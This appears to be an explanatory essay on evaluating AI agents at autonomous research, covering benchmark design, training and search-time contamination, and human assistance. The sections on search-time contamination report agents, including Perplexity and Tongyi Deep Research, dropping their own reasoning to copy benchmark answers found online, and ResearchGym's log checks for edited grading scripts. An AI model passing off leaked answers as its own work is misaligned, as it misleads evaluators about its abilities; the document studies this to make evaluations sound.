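# Evaluating AI systems on autonomous research: task choice, contamination and human help

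## What the evaluations measure, and how contamination and help distort them

An autonomous research evaluation tests how well an AI system can carry out a research task with many steps without human help on its substance. The system is usually an agent, meaning a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that can also run code, search the web and act on the results, often for hours or days. It may have to prove a theorem, speed up the training of another model, or write a paper on a question with no published answer. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research, but there is little evidence on how well they do open-ended research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

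An agent's score alone does not show why it succeeded. The agent may have worked out the answer itself, or it may have seen all or most of the answer in its training data or on the web. A person may have supplied the key step. Someone may also have picked the problem from a long list because it turned out to be solvable.

### The parts of an evaluation

Every such test has a question, some starting material, tools, a harness, a budget of time and money, and a grader. *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, has a compact notation for most of these. A task is a triple

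I = (R, T, g)

where R is a starter repository of code, T is a description of the goal, the experimental constraints and the baseline scores, and g is the grader. A budget B, in hours and in fees for model use, can cap the run. The baseline is the starting solution or score that the agent has to improve on.

Evaluations vary greatly in what the agent is given to start with. Some evaluators give it a working program to improve. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, specifies only a problem, a dataset and a metric, so the agent has to build its first solution from scratch.

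The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a harness helps. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, had solved 13 problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Gemini Deep Think, another agent on the same underlying model, solved 8 of those 13 with about twice the computation. The comparison is biased in Aletheia's favor because it includes only problems that Aletheia had solved. Still, a result of this kind depends on both the model and its harness.

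Money complicates comparisons in the same way. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent that climbs a ranking by making ten times as many model calls may simply be more expensive. Evaluators who want to see the best a model can do spend freely on purpose. The prompting, tools and budget they use for this are called elicitation. A failure under poor elicitation is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) add in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a single success under lavish elicitation can show that something is feasible but still reveal little about a typical attempt.

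The grader may be a program or a human expert. Programs cost little to run and give repeatable results, but they only work where someone can define a metric for success in advance, which is not possible for much research.

### Which stages of research a test covers

Research consists, roughly, of choosing a question, forming hypotheses, running experiments, judging the results and writing them up. Most tests cover only part of this. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce published studies from the original code and data, so they are given the question and the hypothesis. In ResearchBench, they generate hypotheses but run no experiments. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) limit the tests in *First Proof* to the final and best-specified stage of mathematical research, proving a statement that someone has already formulated. They add that most of the important work lies in figuring out what the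 question is.

Even the broader tests tend to have people choose the research question. AIRS-Bench covers the work from hypothesis to analysis, but its designers chose the problem. Of the 24 working systems whose papers Ding and colleagues read in full, 21 had at least one disclosed human input, often the topic or a template. Their survey separates initiative (who picks the problem or the next action) and execution from judgment (who decides whether a finding is new, valid and sufficiently supported), because a system can automate much of the work without automating any of the judgment.

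A single label such as "autonomous" hides these differences, and people apply it inconsistently. When a second reader re-rated ten of the systems in the survey using only their abstracts, the two readers agreed on the level of autonomy only half the time. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted work in information theory, avoids the single label by classifying each of four research stages separately. The same problem arises inside companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a range from operational decisions that serve a human goal to the choice of research directions, and warns that company-wide averages can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

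### Routes of contamination

Contamination occurs when a system gets a test's answer, or material that gives much of it away, other than through its own work on the task. This can happen in five main ways.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a published test and its answers. The usual defence is to build tasks from material that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Ding and colleagues cite one measurement of the effect of contamination. When researchers faithfully re-created a well-known mathematics test with new questions, some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%. Research tests are probably more exposed to contamination than that test was, because their targets often come from published papers.

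Soft contamination is training on material that is equivalent or very similar in content to a test item but worded differently. A search for matching text will miss it. Kapoor and colleagues list close paraphrases of test items among the ways in which tests leak into training data. Of these routes, soft contamination is the hardest to condemn outright, because human researchers also learn from similar problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that one problem in the second round of First Proof was analogous to a problem its contributor had already solved in print. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating the published proof, and several solutions reused the contributor's phrasing and even the labels in his argument without citing him. The proofs count as solutions, but they are much weaker as evidence of original thinking.

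An agent with web access may find the test, its source or its answer online during the test, which is called search-time contamination. A knowledge cutoff doesn't prevent this. Banning web access does, but it makes the test less realistic, because real researchers look things up as part of their work. If evaluators allow web access, they struggle to tell whether the agent solved the task or looked up the answer. This gets harder as more material appears online, so results from the same test run a year apart aren't directly comparable.

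Sometimes the literature already contains an answer that the people who set the test don't know about. The First Proof organisers tried to guard against this by giving candidate questions to AI systems beforehand and dropping any for which a previously unknown answer surfaced. They discarded two problems this way in the second round. One reduced immediately to a known result, and for the other, a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly. For famous open problems, no search can fully rule out an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an account of an AI proof, states only that none had turned up "as of the date of this writing".

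Evaluators often check whether a question is too easy by typing it into a commercial model, and the company may keep it. For their first round, Abouzaid and colleagues switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still retained the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round, they pre-tested the problems only on models available under zero data retention, where the provider stores nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so they could not try the problems on it in advance, although it was one of the four systems they later tested.

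A simple calculation shows how much any of this can move a score. If c is the share of contaminated tasks, q the success rate on them and p the success rate on clean tasks, then

score = c × q + (1 − c) × p.

Suppose 40% of the tasks are contaminated, and a system solves 95% of those and 30% of the clean ones. Its score is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.56, or 56%. If the two groups of tasks are equally hard, it would have scored 30% without the leaked answers. Another system that solves 45% of all the tasks without leaked answers would rank below it.

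Evaluators can also calculate the clean success rate from the score, but only if they know c, the share of contaminated tasks, and they seldom do. With q still at 95%, a score of 56% implies a clean success rate of 46% if contamination affects a fifth of the tasks, and 17% if it affects half.

### Human input, from slight to heavy

Assistance is human input that does part of the research. The kinds below are in order of strength, but the order is only approximate because a good hint about method can help more than any amount of proofreading.

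| Human input | What the system no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Judge which question is worth asking and within reach |
| Revealing that an answer exists, or which way it goes | Decide whether to prove or refute, and when to give up |
| Suggesting a method | Search among approaches |
| Asking for another try | Notice that the first attempt failed |
| Reporting errors | Find out where it failed |
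| Picking the best output | Tell its good results from its bad ones |
| Repairing the write-up | Close the gaps in the final argument |

Researchers draw the line at different places on this scale. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* a result counts as "essentially autonomous" even if people posed the question and corrected minor inaccuracies. In a different project covered there, Aletheia produced a proof outline with the crucial ideas and two human authors worked out the details, and that counts as collaboration. The verdict on Erdős problem 728 turned on something smaller. A rumour went round that the AI's second output had built on one mathematical observation by a human, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* treats such an observation as enough to cost the result its autonomous status. (The rumour was wrong.)

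Some help is easy to overlook. Anyone who read the First Proof announcement knew that each question had an answer with a proof of roughly five pages, which is more than a mathematician knows at the start of a project. The organisers did limit help in their own trials. To keep to a clear protocol, they neither re-ran their queries nor continued the conversations, although they expected that interaction would produce better answers.

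Selection among attempts is also easy to overlook. Aletheia ran twice on the ten First Proof problems. By the majority view of the experts, one run got 4 right and the other 5, but counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives 6. In the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared selecting the best of several attempts to several students working separately and then handing in only the best solution. Selection is part of the system under test if the harness does it, but if a person does it, it is human help, and readers need to know how many problems and attempts were tried, including failures.

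Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measured the effect of human direction more directly. They had an agent build tests that other AI systems would find hard, so a lower score meant better work by the agent. On its own, the agent produced a test on which Meta's model Muse Spark scored 90. When a human gave the agent a one-sentence aim, to test whether an author's rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism, the score fell only to 84.4. With a detailed specification and a curated list of sources, it fell to 43.5. The gap is large, but the unaided figure comes from a single run on a topic the agent chose, and the detailed version supplied material as well as direction.

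The researchers' other comparison is cleaner. When a run on a different test stalled, they split it into two branches with the same agent, aim and sources. They gave one branch three instructions about how to build the tasks, but none about what to measure. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 on that branch and 88.1 on the other. Researchers might leave mid-run instructions like these out of a write-up.

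Logistical help, such as restarting a machine after a crash, doesn't help the agent with the research itself. Kapoor and colleagues counted five human interventions when an agent built a phone app and took it through Apple's review. Four came from Apple's rules or a software crash, and one came from the agent's own failure to find login details it already had. They concede that calling the crash an infrastructure problem was a judgment call. Other interventions can be harder to classify. Kirgis and colleagues describe those in their own experiment as logistical or late, but one was a 24-hour extension after the agents had handed in drafts that the agents themselves rated below the bar, which seems closer to asking for another try.

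All of this requires knowing what the humans did, and outsiders often do not know. Google and OpenAI solved far more problems than the public in the first round of First Proof. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* listed undisclosed input from human mathematicians as one possible explanation, along with better unreleased models and better harnesses. Google said that no human had intervened. The organisers ran every test themselves in the second round.

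### Why small help matters over many steps

Human help has a larger effect on an agent's success rate when the task is long. If a research project has twenty steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a person supplies five of the steps, fifteen remain, and the chance rises to 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The agent finishes about 70% more often, even though it is no better at any step.

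The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent and that no failure can be repaired. Neither assumption holds in real runs. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues observed caught some of their own mistakes. When one agent's main finding appeared to reverse, it checked the statistics and found the error. Such repairs raise the true chance of success above 12%. But both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, so one early misjudgment affected all their later work.

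Steps also differ in difficulty. Referees in the second round of First Proof repeatedly found that AI proofs treated the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones. Suppose nineteen of the twenty steps each succeed 90% of the time and the remaining one only 10%. Without help, the agent finishes about 1.4% of the time. A single hint that settles the hard step raises that rate tenfold, to about 14%.

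## Tests built from published papers: ResearchGym, FIRE-Bench and REE

A published paper is a convenient basis for a research test because it already contains a question that experts thought worth asking, the data, a way to measure success and an answer. To turn it into a task, designers remove the authors' new method and keep almost everything else, including the datasets, the code for the older methods that the authors tried to beat, and the scoring scripts. The agent must devise its own method, and the designers compare its score with the published one.

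*RSI-Atlas* (2026), which presents a set of tasks drawn from chains of related papers, lists several tests of this kind. They differ most in how they grade the agent's work. In AI-Researcher, language models compare the agent's output with the hidden paper. In another test, a language model applies rubrics that experts wrote. ResearchGym runs the agent's code and computes the same metric as the paper.

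However these tests are graded, the answers have already been published. The usual protection against contamination is to pick papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

### One ResearchGym task from start to finish

*ResearchGym* came out in February 2026. Its designers began with 1,387 papers that had received special distinction at four AI conferences in 2025, recent enough that the leading models of the time had probably not trained on them. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, recorded on a standard card whether each paper had public code and an objective metric, and how much graphics memory its experiments needed. Automatic filters then dropped surveys, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments were too large for one modest graphics card, which left 90 papers. The designers reviewed these by hand, kept five, and divided them into 39 sub-tasks.

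The test covers research that is cheap to run, easy to score, and known to have been done successfully before. An agent that does well on it might not do well on a question that may have no good answer.

One of the five papers is about tokenization, the step that splits text into pieces (tokens) before a language model processes it. An ordinary tokenizer can break the name of a chemical compound into meaningless fragments, which makes a model worse at materials science. The agent gets a starter repository with the datasets and working versions of the older tokenizers. Its task is to raise the scores on 12 sub-tasks, such as finding the names of materials in a passage or classifying the relation between two of them. The task description includes a results table with blanks for the agent's own method. The agent can run the grading script at any time. The script computes F1, a score that is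 high only if the system finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. The agent has 12 hours and can spend $10 on model use, which at GPT-5's prices bought about 40 million tokens of input and 0.4 million of output.

Before using a task, the designers put the withheld method back into the repository and checked that it still produced roughly the published scores. This rules out the possibility that agents fail because the repackaged task can't be solved. The designers also checked by hand that the starter code ran and contained no trace of the withheld method. The agent could search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and 160 addresses related to the papers were blocked. A second AI agent then checked the logs for edited grading scripts, leaked test data and suspiciously perfect results.

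The best of the older tokenizers had an F1 score of 84.40 on the main sub-task, averaged over categories. The human researchers' published method scored 85.35, less than one point higher. The designers ran a GPT-5 agent on the task three times. In every run it tried to protect chemical terms from being split, which was a sensible enough idea, but two of the runs produced no valid result on the main sub-task. The third scored 41.85, about half of what the agent would have got by submitting the code it started with.

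### One success in fifteen runs

Three of the other four tasks went better, and the last one in the table below went even worse. The scores are for each task's main sub-task, and higher is better.

| Task | Strongest baseline | Agent's best of three runs | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 |
| Tokenizing materials-science text (F1) | 84.40 | 41.85 | 85.35 |
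| Matching images with text (recall) | 60.65 | 58.95 | 63.35 |
| Explaining predictions about time series (score A) | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 |
| The same task (score Z) | 0.573 | 0.525 | 0.602 |
| Reusing past experience in trial-and-error learning (return) | 3,395 | 1,407 | 4,102 |

In all, the agent beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 runs (6.7%) and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.7% success rate would be 0.2% to 32%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the agent attempted each of five tasks three times.

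The one success was on the time-series task, which had two headline scores. The agent far exceeded the published method on score A but fell short of even the baseline on score Z. *ResearchGym* puts its improvement over the baseline at 11.5%, the average of a 31% gain on score A and an 8% loss on score Z. The run surpassed the human solution on average, but a reviewer would still want to know why the two scores disagree.

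*ResearchGym* also expresses each result as a ratio,

normalized performance = agent's score / published score,

and this can make failures look respectable. On the first task in the table, the best run reached 94% of the published result, yet the agent would have reached about 99% by resubmitting the baseline. A measure of how much of the human improvement the agent matched would be

(agent's score − baseline) / (published score − baseline),

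which is zero for an agent that changes nothing. It has its own trouble, though. Where the human improvement is tiny, as it is for the tokenizers, the denominator is close to zero and the result swings wildly. The plain count of runs that beat the baseline is cruder but hard to misread.

The agent failed often, and its results did not improve when the designers resumed the best run of each task with another 12 hours and another $10. Gains generally flattened out after about nine hours, and the agent spent the rest of its time on retries and debugging. Two commercial agents did not do clearly better. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 63% of the sub-tasks, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, completed 43%, but neither beat a published result on any main sub-task. Both had newer models and double the budget, so their higher completion rates can't be credited to the harness alone.

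The logs contain many failures that have little to do with scientific insight. In a version of the harness that allowed parallel experiments, one agent launched three training jobs, assumed from their empty logs that they had crashed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Another agent checked on a stalled job for more than ten minutes without noticing that the last line of its log never changed. Such a run is scored as a research failure, even though the agent mostly failed at managing its jobs.

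### Why REE's scores are so much higher

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) reported very different results nine months later. It contains 100 problems from 23 scientific domains, each taken from active research and reviewed by experts in the field. An agent gets a working solution and up to 12 hours to improve it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both passed the expert solution within two hours.

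EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the agents could use development data while they worked, but hidden test cases decided the final score. This makes it harder to win by tuning a program to the examples at hand. It also reports that the two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, beat the experts on 67 and 61 problems. Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72, so most of its wins weren't marginal. But each system had only one attempt at each problem. With 100 problems, the five-point gap between the two leaders is about the size of its standard error, so it is weak evidence of which is better.

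The difference between 6.7% and 86% reflects at least two changes, one in the models and one in what counts as success. A third test, FrontierCS 2, helps to separate them because it is built much like ResearchGym and its top performer is the model that also leads REE. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how researchers at Berkeley made the test by deleting the key contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers and asking agents to write something better than the original.

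| | ResearchGym | REE | FrontierCS 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 in AI | 100 in five areas of science | 48 in computer science |
| Agent starts with | Older methods | A working solution | The authors' code without its key part |
| Agent must beat | The strongest older method | An established expert solution | The authors' own code |
| Main limits | 12 hours, $10 | 12 hours | 5 hours, no internet |
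| Model | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Successes | 1 of 15 runs | 86 of 100 problems | 28 of 48 tasks |

The same model's success rate is 86% on REE but 58% on FrontierCS 2, so the choice of test can change a score by 28 points. The tests also differ in subject matter and time limit, so the gap doesn't only reflect how hard it is to beat a paper's own method.

The expert solutions in REE are established ones, and in that respect they may have more in common with ResearchGym's baselines than with its withheld methods, which were new enough to win distinctions at leading conferences. REE is also forgiving in a way that ResearchGym isn't. An agent that starts from a working program and keeps only the changes that help should rarely end up much worse than it began. ResearchGym's agents had to fill in a row of the results table for a method of their own, and several of them never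 produced a valid number. (AIRS-Bench, which gives agents no starting code at all, is stricter still.)

The choice of model also matters, probably a great deal. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turns papers into tasks automatically and reimplements each paper's method as the baseline. Its designers drew 120 tasks at random before seeing any scores, which helps guard against choosing tasks that favor a particular conclusion. They ran four models in the same harness, so only the model differed. After three sessions of at most an hour each, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.80 on held-out data and the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33. Opus 5 also did better after its first session than Haiku did after its third, so extra sessions did not make up for the weaker model.

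The two models that lead REE also do well against stronger references. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives agents six jobs that go into building AI systems and compares their results with human-made solutions. One job is to train a language model from scratch, scored by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text (lower is better). Opus 5.5 got 12.77 and GPT-6.1 Sol 13.33, against 14.17 for the recipe behind OLMo 2, an openly documented model. On post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, no agent beat the human baseline of 0.539, though Opus 5.5 came within 0.006 of it. GPT-5's difficulties in ResearchGym are a poor guide to what these models can do, but it is unclear how much of the jump from 6.7% to 86% is due to the models and how much to the easier target.

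Xuan reports that the agents' best REE solutions mostly tailored or combined methods already established in the field. A lot of good human research does the same, and a scientist with a slow program would be glad of a faster one. Still, the 86% figure measures how well agents apply what a field knows to a particular problem, not the share of problems on which they had a new idea.

GPT-5 worked from known methods too. ResearchGym examined more than 20 runs of the task on learning without forgetting. Every one added a small set of trainable weights to the model and penalized changes to whatever mattered for earlier tasks. The agents' methods had different names but were interchangeable. The task left the approach open, and the instructions encouraged a literature search, but the agents seldom made one. Recombining known methods lost to the baseline in ResearchGym but beat the experts in REE.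 Some of the difference comes from better engineering, and some from the fact that a well-chosen standard method does better against an established solution than against a prize-winning one.

Selecting tasks by knowledge cutoff would do little to protect REE from contamination. The field already knows the established solutions, so the models have very likely seen them or something close to them. An agent has to beat the established solution, so reciting it would not be enough to win. But if someone has since published a better method, an agent could win by remembering that one.

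### FIRE-Bench and its check for contamination

In ResearchGym and REE, agents try to produce a program that scores well, while in *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) they try to rediscover published findings. The findings come from 30 papers on the behavior of language models, taken from leading conferences in 2024 and 2025, and ten papers from neighboring fields.

FIRE-Bench builds each task from a published paper, which a language model lays out as a tree. The broad question is at the root, narrower questions branch off it, and the individual experiments are the leaves. Each task is based on a leaf that corresponds to one of the paper's main results. The agent gets the question one level above that leaf, along with the datasets and evaluation criteria, and has to design the experiment. For example, one paper had examined how a model's accuracy depends on where in a long text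 the relevant information appears. The agent got that question and had to find that accuracy is high when the information is at the beginning or the end and lowest when it is in the middle.

For grading, a language model splits both the agent's conclusion and the paper's into single claims and checks which of them match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found, and

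F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the paper makes four claims and the agent makes five, three of which match the paper's, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is about 0.67. When Wang and colleagues compared the automatic grading of a third of the material with human judgment, the two mostly agreed (F1 of 0.89). The best agents, running models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored below 50 out of 100, and their scores varied a lot from run to run. Most errors came from planning the research and drawing conclusions rather than from coding and running the experiments. ResearchGym's designers report nearly the reverse and blame execution, but the FIRE-Bench experiments involve no large-scale training, so less can go wrong in running them.

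Contamination is a more serious threat in FIRE-Bench than in ResearchGym, because an agent that remembers the U-shape can simply write it down, while one that remembers the right tokenizer still has to build it. The paper that reported the U-shape is also among the best known on language models. Wang and colleagues could not rely on dates alone to rule out contamination, because some of their source papers appeared before the models' cutoffs and others after.

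Wang and colleagues used this mixture to check for contamination. If models were drawing on memory, they should do better on papers from before their cutoff. But older tasks might also be easier, which could produce a similar gap without any contamination. Suppose agents score 60 on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones whatever the date, and two thirds of the older tasks are easy but only one third of the newer ones. The older group then averages 50 and the newer one 40. The researchers therefore compared performance before and after the cutoff within each level of difficulty, and found no strong evidence of systematic contamination.

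This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison could easily miss an effect large enough to matter. If the 30 core tasks split evenly around a model's cutoff and scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100, which is a plausible guess, the difference between the two halves' average scores has a standard error of about 11 points. If memory raised scores on the older tasks by 10 points, a conventional significance test would detect it only about 15% of the time. Sorting the tasks by difficulty removes some of the noise but leaves only a few tasks in each group.

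Comparing results on tasks from before and after the cutoff could miss soft contamination, even with thousands of tasks. A paper from after the cutoff may report something that earlier papers, blog posts or forum discussions had already suggested. Models would then have an advantage on both groups of tasks, and the difference between the groups would stay near zero. The comparison can detect only contamination that begins when the paper appears.

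### How much a leaked idea helps

Most measurements of contamination use short questions, including the one Ding and colleagues cite, which used a re-created mathematics test. It isn't obvious how these results apply to a 12-hour research task. A leaked answer to a short question is the whole solution, but for a research task the training data may contain the central idea, the finished code or only a related method, and the agent has to do the rest.

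An experiment in *ResearchGym* comes close to measuring how much a leaked method would help an agent, although it was designed to test whether GPT-5 failed for lack of ideas. The agent received a short description of the withheld method, without code or settings. With this hint it completed 56% of the sub-tasks, compared with 26.5% without it, and its average normalized score rose from 0.39 to 0.53. On the tokenization task it scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 in its best unaided run. But it did not match the published result on any of the five tasks. On the task about reusing past experience, the agent wrote a faithful plan for the method, but the component meant to generate training examples never produced any, and the agent scored 0.02.

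These are single runs, so the figures could easily have come out differently. Taken at face value, they suggest that GPT-5 gained little from a leaked idea because it could not reliably carry it out. A more capable model would gain more from the same leak. Roughly, an agent succeeds with probability i × e, where i is the chance that it hits on the right idea and e is the chance that it can carry the idea out. A leak raises i to 1. If i is 0.2 without the leak, the leak raises the success rate from 2% to 10% when e is 0.1, and from 16% to 80% when e is 0.8.

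| Chance of carrying out the idea | Success without a leak | Success with a leak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 0.8 | 16% | 80% | 64 points |

Contamination studies on small models could therefore badly underestimate how much a leak helps a strong research agent. They could also overestimate it, because a memorized answer is enough for a short question, while no training text contains the right response to every crash and odd result in a 12-hour run. Which effect is larger depends on the task. FIRE-Bench grades a few sentences, much like the answer to a short question. ResearchGym requires a working method, so a leak helps only as far as the agent can implement what was leaked.

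The hint also left out the code, which makes it a conservative stand-in for real contamination in that respect. The papers in ResearchGym all have public repositories, and a model trained on a paper's repository might reproduce large parts of the method.

### Why a test based on dates expires

With each new generation of models, knowledge cutoffs move forward and some "unseen" papers become possible training data. The ResearchGym papers date from 2025 and were chosen with models like GPT-5 in mind. For a model with a 2026 cutoff, all five may be in the training data, along with later papers that cite and improve on them. FIRE-Bench's contamination check also stops working once a model's cutoff is later than the benchmark's newest source paper, because there are no tasks from after the cutoff to compare with.

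Even at the start, a model may have trained on papers whose conference dates fall after its cutoff. Many papers circulate as preprints months before the conference. Three of ResearchGym's five papers come from ICLR, which reviews papers openly, so the public could read the submissions in autumn 2024. Companies may also continue to train a model on newer material after the cutoff date they announce.

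Publishing a test shortens its useful life, because later models may be trained on it. ResearchGym released its code and the full records of its agents' runs, which lets others check the results but also puts the tasks online with many attempts at solving them.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce published papers, guards against contamination by hiding most of its tasks rather than by relying on publication dates. It released 12 of its 93 tasks, one from each research area, and kept the other 81 hidden. This protects the grading criteria for the hidden tasks but not the papers, which anyone can read. That is tolerable in a reproduction test, because the agent is supposed to arrive at a known result. Hiding tasks would help a test like ResearchGym less, because there the paper itself is the answer.

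Expiry also makes it harder to explain the gap between ResearchGym and REE. The best experiment would be to run Claude Opus 5.5 on ResearchGym's five tasks, but if it succeeded, nobody could be sure whether it had become better at research or had read the papers. Designers could instead build new tasks from papers that appeared after the newer model's cutoff and run both the old and new models on them. The old model has an earlier cutoff, so neither would have seen the papers, and the difference in their scores would reflect ability rather than a head start. They have to do this while the old model is still available, and they have to repeat the slow work of finding suitable papers, removing the methods and checking that the tasks still run.

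## Agents that find the answers online during the test

Building a test from papers newer than the model does not prevent search-time contamination, in which an agent finds the answer online while it works. Han, Mankikar and colleagues named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) after they found Perplexity's search agents copying answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. One agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with a different one it found in an uploaded copy of the test.

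*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem more closely in agents that search the web over many steps, read pages and combine what they find. The test questions came mostly from medical exams and have short, known answers. Answering them is very different from doing a research project, but they let an evaluator see when an answer reaches the agent.

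### Three levels of leakage

The mildest level is benchmark metadata leakage, in which a search result names the benchmark or points to a site that hosts exam questions. For example, an agent looking up a symptom might get back a Hugging Face address containing "medqa", the name of one of the benchmarks. This counts as leakage even if the agent doesn't open the page. A program detects it by comparing every address in the search results with a list of dataset names, hosting sites and flashcard sites. The list also contains everyday words such as "test" and "question", so the program could wrongly flag an ordinary page about a blood test.

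In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording, or the passage from which someone made the question, but not the answer. It might find the journal article that supplied the case, for example. The detector looks for the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page and the question share:

overlap = length of the longest shared stretch / length of the question.

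If a question has 400 characters and the page repeats 300 of them in a row, the overlap is 0.75. This measure works well for finding copies of a question but less well for finding source passages, which may not use the question's words.

Explicit answer leakage means that a page gives the question and its answer together. Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, was partway through a MedQA question when it found the answer on the homework site Chegg. It dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. The detector for this kind of leakage is a language model that reads the retrieved text alongside the question and the correct answer. It flags a page only if the page repeats a long stretch of the question word for word and pairs it with the answer. The detector ignores soft contamination by design, so a nearly identical question about a patient of a different age doesn't count.

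Wang and colleagues checked the answer detector by hand. About 95% of its flags on MedQA were correct. On part of another benchmark, Medbullets, all its flags were correct, but it missed about a sixth of the leaks. That last figure is based on a handful of cases.

### How often agents found the answers

The main experiment used Tongyi Deep Research because its logs record every search, page and intermediate step. The table gives the share of questions on which each kind of leakage occurred at least once, and a question can count in several columns. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

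| Benchmark | Questions | Any leakage | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Most of the leakage on every benchmark is of the mildest kind. MedMCQA has by far the highest rates of the two more serious kinds. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which exam-preparation sites copy freely. The agent found the answers to almost a quarter of its questions.

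Three commercial agents each answered the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu for none. But Gemini scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. Leaked answers can add little to the score of a model that already gets nearly every question right.

Valyu's clean record seems to come from its search system, which draws on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. When Wang and colleagues gave Valyu 100 questions made from PubMed abstracts, it found the answers to 65 of them, though their main text puts the rate at 78%. So limiting search to curated sources protects a test only if those sources don't include the material the test was made from.

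### How much the scores fell

Wang and colleagues conclude that search-time contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. This matches the result on HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% on all questions and 20.8% on those without any leakage. The last column below, calculated from the published counts and success rates, excludes only the questions with a leaked answer.

| Benchmark | All questions | Without any flagged question | Without leaked answers only |
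|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 91.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 94.9% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| MedMCQA | 87.3% | 90.2% | 84.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 24.8% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 76.2% | 74.4% | 75.8% |

The 4-point fall is weak evidence of inflation. The agent answered 21 of the 72 flagged HLE questions correctly and 16 of the 77 others, a gap of about 8 points with a standard error of about 7. Only three of the flagged questions had a leaked answer, so those leaks added at most 2 points to the agent's score.

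On MedMCQA, removing the leaked answers lowers the score by nearly 3 points, while removing all the flagged questions raises it by about as much. The rise is probably because the agent searches longer on hard questions and so is more likely to come across a suspicious address, which would make the flagged questions harder than the rest. The opposite bias is also possible, because popular questions may be both easier and more widely copied.

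Success rates within a single run are less affected by this problem because the question stays the same. In MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 90% of the time just after. The 8% figure is somewhat too low because Wang and colleagues counted steps where the agent had no answer yet as wrong. Still, after metadata leakage alone, the success rate fell from 48% to 31%, so seeing the benchmark's name in a search result does not seem to help.

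### Removing questions or running them again

Removing the contaminated questions measures inflation correctly only if they are as hard as the others, which Wang and colleagues assume. As before, let c be the share of contaminated questions, q the success rate on them and p the success rate on the clean ones. Let r be the rate at which the agent would have solved the contaminated questions without the leak. Then

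fall after removing them = c × (q − p)

true inflation = c × (q − r).

The two agree only when r equals p. To estimate r, evaluators have to block the leak and run the same questions again.

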